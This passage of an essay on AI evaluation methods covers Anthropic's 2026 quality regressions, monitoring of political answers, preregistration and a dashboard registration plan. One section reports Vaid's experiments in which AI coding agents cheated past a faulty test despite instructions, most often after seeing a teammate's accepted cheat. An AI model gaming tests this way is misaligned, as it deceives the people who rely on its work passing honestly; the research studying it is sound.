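- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to reduce delays. It reversed the decision on April 7 after complaints.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
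- On April 16, it told the model to keep its messages short, which hurt the quality of its code. It removed the instruction on April 20.

Users had been complaining since early March. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the overall effect looked inconsistent.

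Running the same tests more often might not have helped. The API was unaffected, so a tracker that used it would have shown no change. A tracker that starts a new session for each task would have missed the March 26 bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Two internal experiments also made that bug harder for Anthropic to reproduce.

The April 16 instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop. If that means 3 points, a tracker with a known baseline of 58% would need about 2,100 independent runs for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, or 42 days at 50 runs a day. Even if rerunning the same tasks cut the number of runs needed to a fifth, detection would take more than eight days, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four.

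An operator can reduce this drawback by using two thresholds. A weak signal and specific complaints from users are enough reason to rerun tasks, compare client versions and ask the company. A public announcement that the model has become worse needs to meet the stricter threshold. Anthropic said specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find and fix the faults. It also promised broader evaluations for every change to the system prompt and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality.

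### The case for monitoring political answers

A change in how a model answers political questions may go unnoticed, whereas faults in a coding tool eventually annoy its users. Metaxa and Engler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in August 2026, call for permanent monitoring of these answers. They cite a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans said they at least occasionally got news from AI. They think single audits are not enough, partly because companies embed models in larger systems and the answers increasingly depend on what the system has stored about each user.

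A monitor that sends fixed prompts without a user history can't measure what people with long histories see. A filter outside the model or, in a coding test, a new client can also change the answers even if the model stays the same.

Metaxa and Engler support their case partly with a 2024 analysis that found ChatGPT had become worse at programming and mathematics. This appears to be the published version of Chen and colleagues' study, whose programming result reversed when formatting was removed. The case for monitoring holds without that example because unannounced changes in refusals or formatting also matter to users.

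The number of requests is a more serious obstacle. AI Watchman's test set has 3,121 pages, so the 15 to 25 repeats that Metaxa and Engler recommend would require about 47,000 to 78,000 requests per model in each round. Even 20 repeats before a suspected change and 20 after it can reliably detect only large shifts on a single page. If a page's refusal rate starts near 50%, it has to move by about 31 percentage points for the change to be statistically significant.

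An operator also has to limit false alarms across many categories. Testing each of 52 categories weekly at the 5% level would produce an average of two or three false alarms a week if the model had not changed. To average no more than one false alarm a year across all 52, the operator can run a betting chart for each category with a threshold of 2,704 (52 categories times 52 weeks). For a given rate of growth, the capital takes about 2.6 times as long to reach that threshold as to reach 20.

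To share the cost, Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and foundations and universities to build shared infrastructure. They also ask for public funding and for laws that protect researchers from lawsuits by the companies they study. Even a monitor that is slow to raise alarms saves earlier answers that researchers couldn't otherwise recover later.

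## Preregistering evaluations

Most of the remedies so far work only if the operator fixes something before seeing results, such as the exclusion rules, the set of prompts or the stakes of a bet. Readers can't check this unless the operator preregistered those choices by publishing them beforehand. Preregistration also separates confirmatory analyses, which test a hypothesis fixed in advance, from exploratory ones, which search the data for new hypotheses.

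### What a registration fixes

A researcher who registers a study fixes in advance the decisions that Gelman and Loken call *φ*. *Preregistration*, a textbook chapter on experimental methods, describes a case where this would have helped. In 2015 Berkowitz and colleagues reported a year-long trial of a free mathematics app, with a chart showing larger gains among families who used it often. Another researcher, Frank, used the public data to compare the two randomly assigned groups directly and found that the app had no significant effect. Outsiders can't tell whether the team chose its analysis after seeing the results. With a registration, they could have checked, and the team would have been protected from suspicion if it had chosen the analysis beforehand.

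A preregistration has to be specific. In *How To Properly Preregister A Study*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2017) advise researchers to imagine a skeptic who wonders, at each decision, whether they tried it more than one way. A plan to exclude "distracted" participants is too vague to satisfy this skeptic, who would need a rule such as excluding anyone who fails two of three comprehension checks. The paper also advises leaving out the literature review and anything else that gives no room for p-hacking, because a long document makes the important decisions harder to find.

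A registered report goes further than preregistration because a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. This also prevents publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to leave null results unpublished.

### Registering after the experiment has run

Psychologists usually register a study before recruiting anyone, but a researcher who studies AI models can run the complete experiment in an evening, register the successful version the next morning, and then collect the data again as if for the first time. How much evidence the second run provides depends on why the first one succeeded.

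If the first result was luck, a second run on new test items has only a 2.5% chance of giving another false positive in the same direction. Reusing the same items carries over any luck in their selection, and with sampling randomness at its minimum, the second data set may be almost a copy of the first.

If the first result came from an unusual prompt, rerunning that prompt on new items will reproduce it. In the earlier example of two models that are equal on average, the best of 20 wordings gave one of them a true lead of about 3.7 points. A registered rerun with that wording on 5,000 new items would be significant about 95% of the time. The rerun would be a valid test of that one wording, but readers would probably take it as evidence about the models in general.

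### A template for experiments on AI models

Vaccaro proposes a registration template with fields for choices that don't arise in studies of people.

| Field | What the researcher records | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", and the date of access | Switching versions after seeing results |
| Settings | Sampling settings, random seeds, and limits on length, time and retries | Giving one condition more room to think |
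| Prompt | The full text, including system messages, examples and the source of any retrieved documents | Rewording until the effect appears |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models the researcher tried, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses | Hiding the search that led to the registered version |
| Main analysis | The primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it | Picking the best of several metrics |
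| AI judge, if any | Its version and prompt, and what happens when judges disagree or refuse | Adjusting the scoring to the results |
| Exclusions | Rules for malformed, refused and filtered answers | Dropping inconvenient answers |
| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt and setting in the check | Reporting only the checks that agree |
| Staged decisions | Rules of the form "if the pilot shows this, we will do that" | Inventing a redesign afterwards |
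| Sharing | Where outputs and code will appear, and a statement that data collection has not begun | Registering a finished experiment |

The staged decisions let a researcher adjust a test that turns out too hard or too easy. In Vaccaro's example, the researcher will give the model 500 more tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and will switch to harder items from a backup set if it is above 90%. Researchers may also depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change.

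The pilot history addresses the problem of researchers searching before they register. Vaccaro describes a researcher who tried 15 prompts before registering one. Trying several prompts is often a normal part of designing an experiment, but the researcher may have kept that one because it gave the expected result.

Readers can't tell from the number 15 whether the researcher kept fixing an answer format, which is harmless, or kept rewriting the prompt until a gap appeared, which is not. If the researcher also published the pilot results for all 15 prompts, readers could see whether the registered prompt was typical. Researchers can still lie about their pilots, as Vaccaro concedes, but a public record makes lying riskier.

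### The one-dollar experiment

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) uses language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. Vaccaro quotes its argument that registration works for traditional experiments because they are expensive, but that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". The experiments in Horton's first version of the paper (2023) cost about $50 in total.

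In a 2026 revision, Horton and colleagues recommend two other defenses against what they call prompt hacking: publishing the code and repeating the experiment under many variations that the researcher only partly controls. In one experiment, GPT-4 played people with different political views and judged whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Horton and colleagues repeated this experiment in ten languages and with ten other products or settings, and had GPT-4 write ten "adversarial" versions intended to change the answers. They report that the effects persisted.

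Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when analyses are easy to redo, because effort no longer discourages researchers from searching through many of them. The same objection once applied to registering meta-analyses, which reuse published studies and are easy to redo, but registries for them now have wide support. Public code lets others repeat the reported analysis but doesn't reveal the abandoned ones, and few reviewers have time to try alternatives themselves.

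The two sides partly have different uses in mind. Horton and colleagues treat simulations mainly as a source of ideas that experiments on people must later confirm, and registration adds little to such exploration. Vaccaro is also concerned with claims about the AI agents themselves, which later experiments on people won't correct. For those claims, a researcher could combine the proposals by registering the list of variations before running them. But registration by itself doesn't discourage searching as much as Vaccaro suggests, because filling in a form takes little time and researchers can search before registering.

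### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah close this gap in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with criteria for which future models are eligible, and runs the registered test on the first eligible model released. Because only the model's developer had access to it before release, no outside researcher could have tuned the prompt to it before registering.

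The definition must let an outsider decide whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming model families and setting conditions such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The plan also needs a rule for abandoning a model. In their study, they moved on to the next release if more than half of a model's answers were invalid.

The protocol was tried on two tasks with no true effect. In the first, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. In the second, models read food diaries from 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. There was no intervention between the two days, so models should pick the second day about half the time.

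Thomas and colleagues ran both tasks on 20 models with 11 configurations, which varied the wording, sampling settings and number of items per request. Some prompts pushed the model towards the false result, for example by describing the second day as a follow-up day on which people might choose healthier food. A configuration counted as a successful hack of a model if it moved the result at least 3 points above the true value.

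| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Hacks among valid combinations | 23 of 197 | 44 of 184 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| 95% interval for that share | 53.5–87.5% | 58.2–83.7% |
| Failures in the registered test | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

The plan for the registered test was published on March 25, 2026, and xAI's Grok 4.20 became the first eligible model six days later. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, GPT-5.4, failed on Grok. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 49% to 97%. GPT-5.4 was not among the pilot models listed in the registration, but adding it did not make the protocol look better, because using GPT-5.3 Chat, released two days before GPT-5.4, would have given five failures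 out of five.

The 53% threshold for the food diaries is too low to show much about hacking. Coin tosses would reach it in about 31% of tries, and the real models did so in 24%. Configurations that had hacked one model also hacked the next in 27% of cases, hardly more often than other configurations did. Most of these hacks were therefore probably due to chance, and testing the same model on new diaries might have revealed this. Only two results reached 59%, which would be significant at the 5% level with 100 valid answers, and both came from a model that gave fewer than 100.

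The peer reviews are better evidence that some hacks persist. Hacks made up 12% of all combinations, but 26% of hacks carried over. Of the six hacks that carried over, four came from prompts with ten reviews in one request. A researcher who happened to register such a prompt could get the same false result from several models in a row.

Someone determined to cheat could also register several hacks privately and report the one that carries over. If each has a 27% chance of carrying over and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of five does is about 80%. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that registration sites counter it by flagging near-duplicates or making plans public after a delay.

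The protocol adds little delay. Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next eligible model from the four companies. The protocol can also confirm real effects. When Thomas and colleagues selected diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, testing the next model confirmed the effect about as often as retesting the same model did.

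The protocol suits research that uses a model as an instrument, such as for labeling texts, where any good model would do. It can't settle a claim about a particular model. If an operator suspects that Claude Opus 5.5 gives worse advice in Spanish, and the next model doesn't, the suspicion about Opus 5.5 may still be correct. Testing Opus 5.5 again with new questions and new wordings would be a better test.

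### Results from medicine and psychology

ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest registry of clinical trials, opened in 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large heart and lung trials published before and after that year. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials showed a benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Other practices may have changed at the same time, but one would expect such a drop if registration kept researchers from choosing the main outcome after seeing the results.

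Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 96% of standard psychology articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for replications and for hypotheses they doubt.

The evidence for ordinary registration is more mixed, according to Maziarz (2026), *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* In one study it reviews, about half of registered psychology experiments did not report all their planned hypotheses. In another, only one of 27 studies disclosed every departure from its plan. An analysis of field experiments in economics concluded that a sufficiently detailed plan can reduce p-hacking.

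Researchers also fail to register decisions they don't notice making. Observers of a registered Dutch clinical trial saw its staff make some choices without considering that alternatives existed. In an AI evaluation, the software's default number of retries could easily be such a choice.

Some departures from the plan improve a study. An evaluator who discovers that a server has been cutting off long answers should fix the problem even if the plan doesn't mention it. Readers need to know about the change and, if possible, see the result without it.

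### Philosophical objections

Maziarz argues that a field would still produce many contradictory results even if every team registered a plan and followed it exactly. Journals reward findings that differ from earlier ones, and small changes in design can change a result. Teams therefore have a reason to register designs that they expect to produce something new, a practice Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". For example, a researcher might compare a drug with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that imitates the drug's side effects.

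This argument applies especially to AI models, because a developer can learn in an afternoon which design favors its product. A company whose model does best with the company's own scaffold could honestly register a comparison that uses it. A complete registry would help readers find studies with other designs, but it wouldn't help them decide which design to believe. Registering a set of designs and reporting the results of all of them is better, and Maziarz also lists such multiverse methods among the more promising reforms.

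According to Maziarz, Szollosi and colleagues hold that a result's credibility depends on how well a theory explains the phenomenon, not on whether statistical tests were used correctly. This criticism of preregistration matters more for explanations than for rankings. For example, preregistering the comparison of May and December would have removed any suspicion that the comparison was selected to support the claim about ChatGPT's winter break, but it would not have explained why the answers were shorter.

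Mayo's account of testing, described earlier, supports preregistration because a registered plan lets outsiders judge whether a study could have exposed a false claim. The psychologist Mark Rubin objects that this works only if researchers are not allowed to depart from the plan. That requirement seems too strict when researchers disclose each departure and also report the planned analysis, because readers can then judge the original test.

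### Seventeen registered experiments on cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and instructions not to use tricks to pass it. In the first experiment, agents worked alone and 7% cheated. In the second, they worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

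Before each experiment, Vaid committed a protocol to the project's repository. It fixed the design, sample size, primary outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and gave a predicted range for each hypothesis. Vaid chose the sample sizes using results from earlier experiments, an approach similar to the staged decisions in Vaccaro's template.

Outsiders can't yet compare these plans with the report, because Vaid will release the protocols only when the article is published. A private repository is also weaker evidence of timing than a public registry, since its owner can alter the dates. Once the protocols are public, readers can check how many results fell within the predicted ranges.

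The paper does disclose several decisions Vaid made during the experiments. In the first experiment, an automatic detector was right about only 78% of the submissions it flagged as cheating, so Vaid revised it. The revised detector was right at least 99% of the time in the next six experiments. AI readers that weren't told the experimental condition had to confirm each flag before it counted, so the detector's false alarms should not have inflated the results much.

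The largest figure in the paper comes from an analysis that Vaid planned after the experiments, though before calculating any pooled result. Vaid pooled ten comparisons and found that seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119. Vaid states that the confirmatory tests are the ones within each experiment.

A second pooling method gave an odds ratio of 63. It left out any model that never cheated in either condition, because an odds ratio cannot be calculated from two zeros, so the 63 describes only models that sometimes cheat. One of the excluded models was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

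Registration also didn't determine what went into the abstract. To study how cheating spreads, Vaid placed agents in networks of 256 with one planted cheater. According to the abstract, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The abstract doesn't mention that the spread depended heavily on the problem. According to the main text, none of the 3,055 agents who worked on the second of two problems cheated.

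None of this casts doubt on the main finding, since forking paths can't plausibly produce a difference between 4% and 94% in samples of this size. Registration matters more for Vaid's smaller contrasts, such as the one between randomly linked networks, where 34% of agents cheated, and clustered ones, where 26% did.

The experiments also show the limits of testing only the next model. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. If Vaid had registered the main comparison for the next release, and that release had been Claude Opus 5.5, the measured effect would have been zero, even though the effect in gpt-5.6-luna is real.

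### A registration for a live dashboard

A dashboard's operator can preregister the rules for running it, even though there is no single round of data collection. Suppose an operator wants to rank six models on 200 new questions a week, with no planned end.

| Part | What the operator registers |
|---|---|
| Claims | For each ordered pair of models, that the first has a higher average score over five listed prompt versions |
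| Prompts and scoring | The full prompts, the scoring code and the version of any AI judge; software randomly assigns one prompt version to each question, the same for every model |
| Questions | Random draws from a large private stock, each used once; the operator publishes a digital fingerprint of the stock, so that later changes would show |
| Threshold | An anytime-valid betting account for each claim, averaging five stakes; the operator announces a claim when its account reaches the threshold |
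| Server errors | Up to three attempts for every model, then a failure |
| Rule-breaking | A failure, if two reviewers who can't see the model's name agree; the page also shows scores under the other counting rules |
| Faulty questions | Reviewers check questions before any model answers them; faults found later go into the change log and don't alter the accounts |
| New models | Every general-purpose model from the listed developers joins on the first Monday after its release |
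| Changes of method | A new version number, with the date and reason in a public log; all accounts restart |
| Exploratory view | Charts by topic, language and prompt on a separate page, labeled as exploratory |

With this threshold, the operator doesn't have to register a sample size or an end date, and can ask more questions in some weeks because two models look close.

The error budget needs a plan, since new models and new versions of the method will use some of it. The operator could give 2.5 of the 5 percentage points to the first version of the method, 1.25 to the second, and so on. Half of the first version's share, 1.25 points, covers the six original models. They form 30 ordered pairs, so a claim about one of those pairs needs a capital of 30/0.0125, or 2,400. The other half covers newcomers, in the shrinking shares described earlier. A claim involving the first newcomer needs a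 capital of about 1,600, and one involving the tenth needs about 395,000.

These thresholds are easier to meet than they look. Suppose two models' results differ on 30% of questions and the better model wins 60% of those, a true gap of 6 points. The operator could announce the better model after roughly eight weeks if both were among the original six, or 13 weeks if one was the tenth newcomer. With a gap of 2 points, the announcement would take more than a year. Until the threshold is met, the page should show the two models as not yet separated.

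Newly added models start with empty records and answer only new questions, alongside all the other models. This is slower than giving them the old questions, but the old questions may have leaked into their training data.

*Preregistration* describes a document of standard procedures that a laboratory registers alongside each new study, and this format suits such rules. The operator could put the table in such a document and write a short registration for each new question. The document should state which text applies if it conflicts with a registration.

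Visitors can search the exploratory page freely. If someone notices that one model does unusually badly on legal questions, the operator can register that claim, give it a share of the error budget like any other new entry, and test it only on questions from later weeks. Links to the exploratory page should include its label so that a shared chart doesn't look like an announced result.

Someone other than the operator should periodically compare the change log with the registration. Psychology researchers often didn't report departures from their plans, and the operator of a dashboard that runs for years has many more opportunities to depart from the registered plan.
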